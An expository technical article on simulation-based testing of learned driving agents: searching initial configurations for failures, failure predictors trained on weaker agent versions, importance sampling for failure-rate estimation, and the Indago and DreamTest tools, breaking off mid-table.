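# Searching for initial configurations that make learned driving agents fail

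## What an initial configuration is and how failures are searched for

A learned driving agent is a program that controls a vehicle by a rule acquired in training, whereas older systems follow rules written by engineers. Developers do much of their testing in simulation, because real crashes are dangerous and rare traffic situations are expensive to stage. The usual test generates many random scenes, lets the agent drive through each one and counts the crashes. This test is weak for an agent that is already good, because the few scenes it cannot handle seldom turn up by chance. Since about 2018, researchers working on learned agents have built methods that search for those scenes deliberately.

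Most of these methods work on the *initial configuration*, which is everything the tester fixes before the simulation starts: the shape of the road and the vehicles' positions, headings and speeds. An initial configuration is *critical* if the agent fails from it, either every time or with substantial probability. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) write in *SPHINX* that agents which handle common driving data well can still fail when a car cuts in suddenly, something hides a pedestrian, or a stationary obstacle requires early braking. Often the agent's cameras have picked up the obstacle, but the agent still reacts too late.

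### How the agent learned to drive

Researchers call the trained rule a *policy*. It takes in the current state of the scene, for example as camera images or a list of positions and speeds, and returns an action such as a steering angle and a braking force. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. The weights stay fixed during testing, so the agent's weaknesses don't change from one test to the next.

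In reinforcement learning the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step *t* it observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward *r*ₜ. Designers set the reward to add points for progress and lane keeping and subtract points for collisions. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes millions of interactions with the environment, which is why so much of the training happens in simulation. The expected value is an average, so a rare disaster barely changes it. If a crash subtracts 100 points and happens once in 10,000 attempts, eliminating it raises the average by a hundredth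 of a point.

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert driver. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy's weights so that its action in each recorded state matches the expert's as closely as possible. It needs no reward. Its best-known weakness is *covariate shift*. The recordings cover the states that an expert gets into, so a policy that drifts slightly off the expert's line reaches states missing from the recordings, where it makes a bigger error and drifts further. Rahmani and colleagues add that hardly any good expert data exist for rare edge cases, which matter most for safety testing.

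### What happens in one test

A simulator is a program that computes a scene step by step. At each step, it calculates the next state from the current state and the agent's action, then returns it to the agent. CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving, includes rendered camera images, pedestrians and weather. HighwayEnv shows traffic in a two-dimensional plan view, and its scenes are much lighter to run. A *rollout* is one simulated run from an initial configuration to the end.

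The *test oracle* is the rule for deciding whether the rollout counts as a failure. Writing a good one is an old difficulty in software testing, known as the "oracle problem", and *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still treats it as unsolved. Testers of driving agents mostly settle for something easy to measure, such as a collision or a car leaving the permitted area.

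The oracle in *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) checks for collisions with vehicles or buildings rather than bizarre steering commands, because a competent agent recovers from most brief steering errors. Pang and colleagues tested this on a reinforcement-learning agent that had won the camera-only track of a CARLA competition. They ran it from 1,000 random initial configurations, for 100 frames each, and forced the steering hard left or hard right in some frames. No run ended in a collision when they altered one frame, and only 11.5% did when they altered half the frames.

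### What the tester varies, and why only at the start

In one initial configuration of the parking task in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023), the agent's car starts at position (0, 0) with heading 0. Parked cars occupy spots 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13 of a car park with 20 spots, and the target is spot 20. A tester may change all of these numbers within limits. For instance, the target spot must be empty, and the car may not start so close to the parked ones that no manoeuvre is possible. The limits are meant to keep every permitted configuration solvable, because testers learn nothing about the agent from a crash that no driver could have prevented.

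Even a few parameters can produce many combinations. In *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification*, Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022) tested an emergency braking system against a crossing pedestrian. They varied the car's position, the pedestrian's position, speed and acceleration, and the weather. With 10, 4, 25, 10 and 10 values respectively, that makes 100,000 combinations, and a sixth parameter with ten values would make it a million. Their own estimate for the five parameters is 248,832, because they use an average of twelve values for each.

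Pang and colleagues considered changing the scene during a run as well, but decided to change only its initial configuration. A driving agent responds to a continuous stream of states, each of which follows physically from the one before. If the tester rearranges the surroundings five seconds into a run, a car jumps from one place to another, and the agent's reaction to that jump may have no counterpart on a real road. A change at time zero keeps the sequence coherent.

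Searching only initial configurations is also more practical, because a tester who controls another vehicle throughout the run has far more possibilities to search. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) gives such a vehicle five possible actions at each of up to 40 steps, which allows 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, action sequences. Humeniuk and colleagues think the extra effort is worthwhile because vehicles whose behaviour is fixed in advance cannot respond to what the agent does, and some failures arise only from that kind of interaction. A search confined to the initial configuration will miss some of them.

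### The formal set-up

The notation that fits most of this work comes from Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), a DeepMind team, in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Write *x* for an initial configuration and *P* for the distribution from which the environment draws it. Write *z* for all the randomness that the tester neither controls nor sees, such as sensor noise or chance inside the policy itself. The failure indicator *c*(*x*, *z*) equals 1 if the rollout fails and 0 if it passes. The failure probability is its mean,

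*p* = E[*c*(*x*, *z*)],

with *x* drawn from *P* and *z* drawn independently from its own distribution.

Averaging over *z* with *x* fixed gives *f*(*x*), the probability that the agent fails from initial configuration *x*. If the agent and simulator are both deterministic, *f*(*x*) is either 0 or 1, and the configurations with *f*(*x*) = 1 form a set with a sharp boundary, called the *failure region*. With randomness, *f*(*x*) can also take values between 0 and 1, so the boundary blurs and the tester must choose a threshold above which a configuration counts as critical.

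### A worked example: braking for a stopped car

Suppose the agent drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stopped car and can brake at 5 m/s². The initial configuration is a single number, the starting gap between the two cars. Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), here 625/10 = 62.5 m. If the agent reacts half a second late, it travels another 12.5 m before braking and needs 75 m in all.

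| Initial gap | Perfect braking | Agent that reacts 0.5 s late |
|---|---|---|
| below 62.5 m | crash | crash |
| 62.5 to 75 m | stops in time | crash |
| above 75 m | stops in time | stops in time |

The failure region is every gap below 75 m, but only the crashes in the middle band are avoidable. If *P* draws gaps uniformly between 50 and 300 m, crashes occupy 25 m of that 250 m range, so *p* is 10%. Half of those crashes are avoidable, but an oracle that checks only for collisions can't distinguish them from the rest.

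Where to draw the line between them is a choice. Humeniuk and colleagues use a safe-distance formula with the same braking of 5 m/s², but allow 0.2 s for reaction and a margin of 5 m. Their formula gives 72.5 m in this example, so only failures in the last 2.5 m of the middle band count as the agent's.

Now suppose the delay, which plays the role of *z*, varies uniformly at random between 0 and 1 s. From a gap of 70 m, the agent crashes whenever the delay exceeds 0.3 s, so *f*(70) is 70%. At 80 m, *f* is 30%, and from 87.5 m upwards it is zero. The overall *p* happens to stay at 10%, but a tester who tries 80 m once has a 70% chance of seeing a pass and may wrongly rule out that gap as a failure.

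The value of *p* depends on *P* as much as on the agent, so a failure rate means very little without the distribution used to measure it. If the gaps are instead drawn from between 50 and 100 m, the original agent, with its constant half-second delay, crashes in half of all runs, although its driving has not changed.

### Finding one failure, finding many, estimating the rate

A tester who wants a single failure can stop at the first rollout with *c* = 1. Researchers call this *falsification*, because one counterexample refutes the claim that the agent is safe. Uesato and colleagues point out that if *f* were known, the fastest method would be to run the agent repeatedly from the initial configuration where *f* is highest.

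That would be a poor way to find many different failures. An engineer who wants to repair the agent gains little from a thousand crashes at a gap of 60 m, and would rather have one of those, one crash on a bend and one with a car cutting in. In practice, search methods tend to converge on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), and Do and colleagues warn that scene generators can collapse to a narrow family of scenes that is easy to optimise. One remedy is to search explicitly for variety as well as failure, as *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) does.

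Estimating *p* is even harder. The tester must reach every part of the failure region and know how probable each part is under *P*. If the method never visits a part that accounts for half of all failures, the estimate will be half the true risk, and the data may show no sign of the error.

The standard survey, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), divides the field slightly differently, into falsification, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. A method can do well at the second task, finding the failure most likely to occur in the real world, while returning only one kind of crash. According to *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), a good estimate of the failure probability *p* also accomplishes the other two tasks, because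 building it requires finding failures and knowing how likely each is.

### What random testing costs

Random testing draws initial configurations from *P* and learns nothing from one rollout to the next. Each rollout passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent rollouts all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

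The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the required number of rollouts is about 3/*p*. The exact number is 29 for the braking agent, whose *p* is 10%, and 2,995 for an agent that fails once in 1,000 rollouts. The first failure takes 1/*p* rollouts on average, but stopping after that many leaves about a 37% chance of having seen no failures.

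Uesato and colleagues encountered this with a simulated humanoid robot meant to stay standing. The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent's entire training used. A developer who ran as many random test episodes as training episodes could easily have seen no falls.

By the same arithmetic, a tester who sees no failures in *n* rollouts can state with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to real roads. Americans suffered 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

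Measuring a failure rate takes far more trials than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring it to within 20% requires observing about 96 failures. That takes about 96/*p* trials, or 96,000 rollouts for the agent that fails once in 1,000. All these figures assume independent draws from *P*. A search method that chooses its initial configurations deliberately breaks that assumption, so the 3/*n* formula does not directly apply when the search finds no failures.

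### What can guide a search

In random testing, most rollouts start from configurations whose outcome is predictable; in the braking example, nine in ten start from a safe gap. A pass-or-fail oracle gives a search method little help in finding unsafe gaps, because gaps of 76 m and 300 m both pass. A graded score is more useful because it measures how close the agent came to failing. Corso and colleagues mention the closest distance between the vehicles as a common choice. The braking agent stops with 1 m to spare from a 76 m gap and 225 m to spare from a 300 m gap, so a method that searches toward smaller margins soon finds the failures.

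The studies in the following sections rely on four kinds of guidance, often in combination. A *failure predictor* is a model, trained on the outcomes of earlier rollouts, that estimates *f*(*x*) without running the simulator, so the tester can screen thousands of candidates and simulate only those with the worst predictions. *Mutation* makes a small random change to an initial configuration already tried. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) uses "fuzzing" to mean generating configurations at random and then mutating them. *Evolutionary search*, most familiar in the form of the genetic algorithm, keeps a population of configurations, scores each with a fitness function such as the closest distance, and produces the next generation by combining and mutating the best. A learned *adversary vehicle* is another car in the simulated traffic, trained with reinforcement learning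 to make the agent under test crash. Humeniuk and colleagues replay its recorded manoeuvres while a genetic algorithm varies the initial configuration.

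## DeepMind's failure predictor for a simulated racing agent

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues built a failure predictor that several later tools for testing reinforcement-learning agents build on. They presented it in 2019 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their driving agent steers a car around a track in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The initial configuration is the shape of the track, which a generator builds from twelve numbers. Any collision with a wall counts as a failure.

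They tested five trained agents, the median of which crashed about once in 1,000 random tracks.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Training a failure predictor requires examples of crashes. If 200 were enough, and the finished agent crashed once per 1,000 rollouts, the tester would have to run it 200,000 times. Those rollouts would already provide 200 crashes to study and a good estimate of the failure rate, so the tester would hardly need a predictor. The simulated humanoid in the same study fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting 200 falls would take about 22 million episodes.

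Uesato and colleagues used rollouts that the developer had already run to train the agent. Earlier versions of the agent crashed far more often, and training on harder tracks than those in the test produced still more crashes. Biagiola and Tonella point out that failures from the start of training give little information about which initial configurations are hard, because the agent then acts at random and often fails whatever the configuration. Uesato and colleagues kept only the last 150,000 training episodes.

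Write θ for whatever distinguishes one version of the agent from another, such as how long it has trained, and *f*(*x*, θ) for the probability that version θ crashes on track *x*. The predictor learns this function from the training record. To test the finished agent, the tester sets θ to the final version and asks for predictions on new tracks. Uesato and colleagues give a simple case in which the approach works:

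*f*(*x*, θ) = *g*(*x*)*h*(θ).

Here *g* depends only on the track and *h* only on the agent. Suppose *g* is 0.5 for a track with a hairpin and 0.05 for a gentle one, and training lowers *h* from 0.4 to 0.004. The early agent then crashes on 20% of its attempts at the hairpin track and 2% at the gentle one, while the final agent crashes on 0.2% and 0.02%. The hairpin track is ten times as dangerous for both agents, but the early agent crashes a hundred times as often, so the tester can learn this tenfold difference between the tracks from far fewer of its rollouts.

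The tester can rank the tracks without knowing the right value of *h* for the final agent. If the predictor's value is fifty times too high, every prediction is too high by the same factor, and the ranking doesn't change.

Real agents may not factor this way. For example, an early version that drives slowly might get safely around a mild bend at the end of a long straight, while a final version that has learned to drive fast might slide into the wall. No single *g* would describe both, and a predictor trained on the slow versions could predict a low risk of failure on that track.

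### The search and what it found

With a trained predictor, the search itself is short:

1. Draw 1,000 tracks at random from *P*, the distribution used for the test.
2. Compute the predicted crash probability of the final agent on each one.
3. Run the agent on the track with the highest prediction.
4. If it doesn't crash, draw 1,000 new tracks and repeat.

Only step 3 uses the simulator. For the median of the five agents, this search took 5 rollouts (1.1 minutes) to reach a crash, while random testing took 1,000 (2.7 hours).

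These figures work out to about 13 seconds per guided rollout and 10 seconds per random one, so scoring a thousand tracks adds only about 3 seconds to the time it takes to drive one. They also mean that roughly one in five of the selected tracks produced a crash, compared with one in a thousand expected by chance.

The size of the pool limits even a perfect predictor. If the tester picks one track out of 1,000, no track can come up more than 1,000 times as often as under random testing, so the chance of a crash can rise at most 1,000-fold. The driving search achieved about a fifth of that. For an agent as reliable as the humanoid, the same pool size could yield at most one failure per 110 rollouts on average, and the tester would need a larger pool to do better. But a larger pool also has a drawback, because the search keeps returning to the small group of tracks the predictor rates highest.

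DeepMind (2019) said that failures which would have taken days to uncover could now be detected in minutes. The "days" can't come from the driving task, where random testing needed less than three hours. They fit the much more reliable humanoid better. DeepMind also described a second approach, in which an optimiser searches directly for situations where the agent earns little reward. This approach needs no training record, but it has to run the agent to score each candidate.

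### Replaying old crashes

A tester who has the training record could skip the predictor and rerun the final agent on the tracks where earlier versions crashed. Uesato and colleagues included this as a baseline. It helped with the humanoid, but in driving it did no better than random testing, so those tracks were apparently about as safe for the final agent as new ones.

Biagiola and Tonella describe two mechanisms that would produce this result. The agent may have kept training after the crash and learned to handle that kind of track. Alternatively, the track may never have been hard. An agent deliberately tries random actions during training, and one of them can send the car into the wall on an easy bend. Replay gives every old crash equal weight, so it uses much of its budget on tracks where the agent crashed only by chance.

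Chance failures affect a predictor less because it combines data from many thousands of rollouts. One unlucky run hardly changes its estimates, so a track's predicted risk stays low if the agent drove similar tracks without failing. The predictor can also estimate the risk of failure on tracks that no version of the agent has driven.

Replay is sometimes useful. In Biagiola and Tonella's parking task, it triggered 31 failures on average, compared with 27 and 13 for their own two best searches. They then trained another parking agent in an emptier car park, so that its training failures would poorly predict its later ones. On that agent, replay found no more failures than random testing. Replay is a sensible first thing to try because it needs no extra model, but its success depends on whether the agent still has the weaknesses it showed in training.

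### From finding crashes to estimating their rate

The search deliberately picks dangerous tracks, so the share of its rollouts that end in a crash says nothing direct about *p*, the failure probability under *P*. *Importance sampling* corrects for the selection. The tester draws tracks from a different distribution *Q*, called the proposal, and multiplies each crash by the weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). If *Q* produces a certain track five times as often as *P* does, a crash on it counts as one-fifth of a crash. After *m* rollouts the estimate is

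*p̂* = (1/*m*) Σ [*P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*)] *c*(*xᵢ*, *zᵢ*).

The estimate's expected value is exactly *p* for any proposal that gives a nonzero probability to every track on which the agent can crash, even if the predictor behind the proposal is bad. A bad predictor makes the estimate less precise because the individual terms vary more widely.

The obvious proposal would draw each track in proportion to *P*(*x*)*f*(*x*), its share of the total risk. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best one is proportional to *P*(*x*)√*f*(*x*) instead. The proof is short. The variance of a single term is

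Σ *P*(*x*)²*f*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) − *p*²,

with an integral in place of the sum if the tracks vary continuously. Only the first part depends on *Q*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that part can never be smaller than (Σ *P*(*x*)√*f*(*x*))², and it reaches this minimum when *Q* is proportional to *P*√*f*.

The square root comes from chance within the rollout. On a track where the agent crashes once in a hundred attempts, most rollouts pass, and the tester has to divide the rollouts between the dangerous tracks and the many safer ones that also contribute to *p*. Without that chance, *f* is 0 or 1 and equals its own square root. The best proposal then draws only tracks on which the agent crashes, and the variance falls to zero. Corso and colleagues explain that nobody can use this proposal in practice because it requires knowing in advance where the agent fails and the value of *p*.

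Suppose 90% of tracks are easy, with a crash probability of 0.0001, and 10% are hard, with a crash probability of 0.01. The overall failure probability is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109. The best proposal weights each group by its share of tracks times the square root of its crash probability, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for easy tracks and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010 for hard ones. Hard tracks therefore make up 0.010/0.019, or 53%, of the draws.

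| Tracks drawn in proportion to | Share of hard tracks | Weight of a crash, easy track | Weight of a crash, hard track | Variance of one term | Rollouts for a 20% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P* (random testing) | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.00109 | 22,900 |
| *P* × *f* | 92% | 10.9 | 0.11 | 0.00109 | 22,900 |
| *P* × √*f* | 53% | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.00036 | 7,600 |

The best proposal cuts the variance, and therefore the number of rollouts needed, about threefold. The obvious proposal doesn't reduce the variance at all. It runs the easy tracks so rarely that each crash there gets a weight of almost 11, and the variance this adds exactly cancels the benefit of seeing more crashes. The same cancellation happens whenever every track has a nonzero chance of a crash.

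To draw from the best proposal, a tester can generate a track from *P*, keep it with probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and otherwise discard it without running a simulation. If the predictor is wrong by a constant factor, the proposal is again unchanged, because the factor cancels when the tester rescales the proposal to sum to one. If risk factorises as *g*(*x*)*h*(θ), a predictor trained on weaker agents would therefore be as good for estimation as for search.

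In the driving task, this estimator needed about 750 rollouts to be as reliable as random testing with 11,000. This reduction of about fifteenfold is far smaller than the 200-fold reduction in the search for a single crash, because an estimator can't use all its rollouts on the worst tracks. It still implies that crashes are concentrated on a small share of the tracks. For example, a perfect predictor would give a fifteenfold reduction if all the risk were spread evenly over one-fifteenth of the tracks.

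### From an accurate estimate to good coverage

Importance sampling fails when the predictor gives dangerous tracks a low score. The tester rarely runs those tracks, and when a crash does happen on one, it gets an enormous weight in the estimate. Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor did not miss a large part of the failure region, because their estimates were accurate after relatively few rollouts.

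The argument is mathematically sound. Let one part of the failure region hold a share α of the total risk, and let ε be the probability that a guided rollout ends in a crash in that part. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that the variance of one term, relative to *p*², is at least α²/ε − 1. If the predictor missed half the risk so badly that ε was one in a million, the relative variance would be at least about 250,000. Random testing of an agent that crashes once in 1,000 rollouts has a relative variance of 999, so such a proposal would do far worse than random testing in the long run.

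The stricter the standard of accuracy, the more coverage an accurate estimate establishes. An estimate that reliably falls within 10% of *p* can't be missing much more than a tenth of the risk. If a tester accepts anything within a factor of three, up to two-thirds could be missing. Coverage here is also measured by probability, so the predictor could miss a failure mode that accounts for 1% of all crashes while barely changing the estimate.

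A more serious difficulty is that checking an estimate's accuracy requires knowing *p*. In the driving task, random testing can supply *p* because the agents crash often enough. With a much safer agent, the tester has no such reference and can judge the estimate only by its *sample variance*, the scatter among the observed terms. The lower limit above applies to the true variance, which includes contributions from crashes so unlikely under *Q* that they never appear in the data.

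Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* how badly this can mislead. In their theorem, *x* has a standard normal distribution and a system fails when *x* is very high or very low, but the proposal distribution covers only the high side. For a driving agent, *x* could be the sharpness of a bend, positive to the right and negative to the left. Suppose the final agent crashes on right-hand bends beyond 4 and left-hand bends beyond −3, but its weaker versions crashed only on right-hand bends. A tester who relies on those versions draws bends from a normal distribution centred on 4.

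The true failure probability is 0.00138, and left-hand bends account for 98% of it. The proposal distribution produces a dangerous left-hand bend about once in a trillion draws. After 1,000 rollouts, the estimate is about 0.00003, roughly 44 times too low, with an apparent standard error of about 7%. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because a dangerous left-hand bend gets an extremely large weight on the rare occasions it is drawn.

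This problem also arises beyond this example. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, show that with too few samples, a badly chosen proposal leads the tester to estimate the probability of a smaller event inside the one of interest. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, had already proved that a small sample variance is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. They show that for any tolerance, the sample variance will very probably have fallen below it by some sample size, which is the same however hard the problem is. They propose checking instead how much of the total weight the largest single weight holds, but they also give a counterexample to this check, in which half the probability is on one point that the sampler almost never draws.

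So the coverage argument works for the driving agents to the extent that random testing confirmed the estimates. It doesn't give the same assurance for agents that fail too rarely for random testing to check the estimates, and those are the agents that importance sampling is meant for.

A partial safeguard is to draw some of the tracks from *P* itself. If one track in ten comes from *P*, no weight can exceed 10, so the variance is at most about ten times that of random testing. There must still be enough of these random draws to find the overlooked failures on their own, which by the 3/*p* rule takes over 2,000 in the example of the bends. Arief and colleagues instead train a classifier to mark out a region guaranteed to contain every failure, then estimate that region's probability, which is an upper bound on *p*. The guarantee requires that if one configuration fails, any configuration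 that is more extreme in every coordinate fails too. The gap in front of a stopped car meets this condition, but the twelve numbers that describe a racetrack may not.

### Failures that the weaker versions never had

The bends also illustrate the main objection to learning from weaker agents, which is that the final version may fail where they did not. Uesato and colleagues found that robustness did not improve steadily with training, so a later version could be less robust than an earlier one.

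Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report how often outcomes change in *DreamTest*. They took training records for three agents: a car that parks, a humanoid, and a camera-guided car in the DonkeyCar simulator. They then reran thousands of the recorded configurations with the final agent. The last column gives new failures as a share of the approximate total in the rerun.

| Task | Configurations rerun | Failure became pass | Pass became failure | Final agent's failures that the record lists as passes |
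|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | about 30% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | about 58% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | about 44% |

On DonkeyCar, the final agent failed 12.8% of the time, slightly more than the 11.5% expected from the record. Taken at face value, the last column is evidence against relying on old failures.

Much of it is probably noise, however. The humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators involve chance, and a configuration that causes a crash half the time will change its label in half of all repeats even if the agent stays the same. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each configuration only once. Biagiola and Tonella treat the parking simulator as deterministic, so a changed outcome there must come from a change in the agent or from random actions during training. Parking has the smallest share of new failures, but it does have some.

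A better test of the weaker-agents assumption is whether a predictor trained on the old record can still rank configurations for the final agent. Xu and colleagues measured how often the predictor scores a failing configuration higher than a passing one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. A simple neural network trained on the DonkeyCar record ranked 70% of such pairs correctly when tested against the recorded outcomes and 69% when tested against the final agent's. The result was 71% both times for the humanoid and rose from 65% to 68% for parking, so on average the outdated labels did little harm to the predictor's rankings.

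The network still puts three in ten pairs in the wrong order, and the average doesn't show whether those errors are concentrated in one kind of crash. If the final agent had one new kind of crash and many old ones, the network could score about 70% and miss the new kind every time. The agreement with random testing makes a large blind spot of this sort unlikely for Uesato and colleagues' driving agents, but a tester would have to check again with another agent.

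### What later work built on the method

Biagiola and Tonella also trained a predictor on the agent's own history, but they replaced the random pool with a directed search. In their experiments, this found about 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' method. *The Pursuit of Diversity* bases its search for variety on Biagiola and Tonella's search.

The earlier models learn only from the initial configuration and the final outcome, ignoring what the agent saw and did in between. *DreamTest*, by Xu and colleagues, uses those intermediate steps to train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene develops from one moment to the next, including the agent's own actions. Given a new configuration, the model generates several imagined rollouts and averages their predicted failures, without running the simulator.

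To test the benefit of the imagined rollouts, Xu and colleagues removed them and used a classifier to predict failure for each configuration directly from what the same network had learned. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing scores the failure rate, 0.115 for DonkeyCar. Removing the rollouts lowered the DonkeyCar score from 0.393 to 0.177 but hardly changed the humanoid score, which went from 0.210 to 0.205. Xu and colleagues suggest that a humanoid's starting posture largely determines whether it will fall, while whether a car crashes depends on a long interaction with the road. If they are right, predicting a crash from the track alone is harder than predicting a fall from a pose, which makes Uesato and colleagues' driving result more impressive.

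The old search procedure worked well with the new predictor on DonkeyCar. Xu and colleagues drew 3,000 random configurations, ranked them with the predictor and simulated the top 50. This found an average of 12.2 failures that were not already in the training record, compared with 3.8 when the same predictor guided a genetic algorithm and 4.7 when it guided hill climbing, a search that improves one configuration in small steps. Both of those searches started from recorded failures and often returned to them. Of the 36.8 crashes that the genetic algorithm produced per 50 tests, 33 were exact repeats. In parking, hill climbing did better than ranking, finding 14.5 new failures compared with 6.6.

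Other work estimates *p* differently. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* addresses systems that return only pass or fail, where methods that need a graded score do not work well. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* lets the proposal depend on the current state of the scene, so the tester can steer a rollout towards failure while it is running. In tests on four systems, this method's estimates were more accurate than those of random testing and earlier importance sampling. Corso and colleagues note that importance sampling generally needs many examples of failure to learn a good proposal. A tester who receives only the finished agent lacks the examples that a developer who kept the training record already has.

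## Indago: searching with a model trained on the agent's past failures

Uesato and colleagues could choose only among randomly generated tracks. Indago, a tool that Biagiola and Tonella published in 2023, instead repeatedly changes a configuration to raise the predicted risk that the agent will fail. The simulator runs only the finished configuration.

### The parking task as 24 numbers

The parking agent controls the throttle and steering. It fails if it hits a parked car or runs out of time before parking in the target spot with the right heading.

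A configuration consists of the target spot, the car's heading, the set of occupied spots and the car's position. The heading runs from 0 to 1 for a full turn, so a car at 0.5 faces the opposite way from a car at 0. Because the predictor's input must have a fixed length, Indago encodes the occupied spots as 20 numbers, each 0 or 1, with one for each spot. The target and the heading add one number each and the position adds two, for a total of 24 numbers.

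The limits on the starting position keep *x* between −10 and 10, near the parking spots, and *y* between −5 and 5, which leaves room to manoeuvre. Indago rejects any change that breaks these limits or puts a parked car in the target spot.

The limits don't guarantee that every permitted configuration is solvable, so Biagiola and Tonella also checked whether the failures they found were avoidable. They resumed training each agent on the configurations from which it had failed, and in every case the agent learned to complete the task.

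### Training the classifier

Indago's predictor is a small neural network classifier. It learns from configurations used in the agent's training, each labelled with whether the agent failed there. Biagiola and Tonella dropped the earliest episodes because they were uninformative. The best cut-off ranged from 10% of episodes for a humanoid robot to half for parking.

Even so, failures were scarce. The parking agent trained for 8,789 episodes, and only 206 failures remained after the first 30%. A classifier that always predicted a pass would have been right about 97% of the time and useless for the search. Indago corrects for this by multiplying each record's contribution to the training error by

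*w* = *N* / (2*n*),

where *N* is the total number of records and *n* is the number with the same label. If 200 of 6,000 records are failures, each failure has a weight of 15 and each pass a weight of about 0.52. Both groups then add up to 3,000.

The resulting classifier was still not very accurate. On held-out parking records, only 24% of the configurations it labelled as failures had really failed, and it caught only 17% of all failures. Biagiola and Tonella deliberately preferred fewer false alarms to fewer misses. They argue that a search needs only a rough direction, since the simulator checks the final result. This is a fair argument for finding some failures, but a weaker one for finding every kind, because the search moves away from any dangerous configuration that the classifier scores as safe.

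### Hill climbing and the genetic algorithm

Hill climbing, one of Indago's two search methods, starts from a single configuration, makes several mutated copies and scores each one with the classifier. If the best copy scores better than the current configuration, the search continues from that copy. It repeats these steps until its time runs out.

In each round, the genetic algorithm carries over the best configurations in its population, then picks pairs of high-scoring parents to produce new ones. It first swaps some of the parents' parts, a step called crossover. For example, suppose one parent has target spot 20 and heading 0.0, and the other has target spot 15 and heading 0.5. If the algorithm swaps everything after the first part, one child has target spot 20, heading 0.5, and the second parent's parked cars and position. The algorithm then mutates the children and keeps the best of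 the parents and children. It also replaces the weakest members of the population to keep the search from stagnating.

Either method returns one configuration per search, so 100 tests require 100 searches.

### Choosing what to change

The simplest mutation picks one part of the configuration at random and changes it by a random amount. Indago can also use the classifier to choose which number to change and in which direction. Because the classifier is a neural network, Indago can calculate the partial derivative ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, where *f* is the predicted failure probability and *xᵢ* is the *i*-th of the 24 numbers. This derivative measures how quickly *f* rises as *xᵢ* increases. Indago changes the number whose derivative has the largest absolute value, increasing it if the derivative is positive and decreasing it if the derivative is negative.

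A derivative describes only the effect of very small changes, but a mutation can turn the car halfway round. The mutated configuration may therefore score lower than the original. If it does, hill climbing discards it.

The search can start from random configurations or from *seeds*, which here are configurations where the agent failed during training. A seed can be a good starting point even if the agent no longer fails there. Biagiola and Tonella give an invented example with target spot 20, heading 0.0 and parked cars in spots 3, 5, 6, 8, 13 and 19. Suppose the agent once failed here, perhaps because of the car right beside the target, but has since learned to park safely, so replaying the configuration would not produce a failure. If the derivative for the heading is the largest and is positive, Indago increases the heading, for instance from 0.0 to 0.5, and the car starts out facing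 away from the target. The agent must now turn around as well as park beside another car, and it may fail again.

### What the searches found

Biagiola and Tonella tested the parking agent, a walking humanoid and a DonkeyCar agent. The humanoid's configuration consists of 47 joint positions and velocities, each within 0.03 of its standard value. The DonkeyCar track consists of 12 commands with values, such as "straight, two units". A valid track does not cross itself and has at least three curves, one of which turns at least 120°.

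Each method produced 100 configurations per agent, and Biagiola and Tonella repeated the experiment ten times. Because chance affects the humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators, they ran each configuration in these two simulators ten times and counted it as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. The full experiment took 210,000 simulations.

One baseline was random testing. The other, called sampling, was Uesato and colleagues' random-pool search using Indago's classifier. Sampling and Indago each had 5 seconds to produce a configuration for parking and the humanoid, and 30 seconds for DonkeyCar. The table gives the average number of failures per 100 configurations.

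| Method | Starting point | Mutation | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
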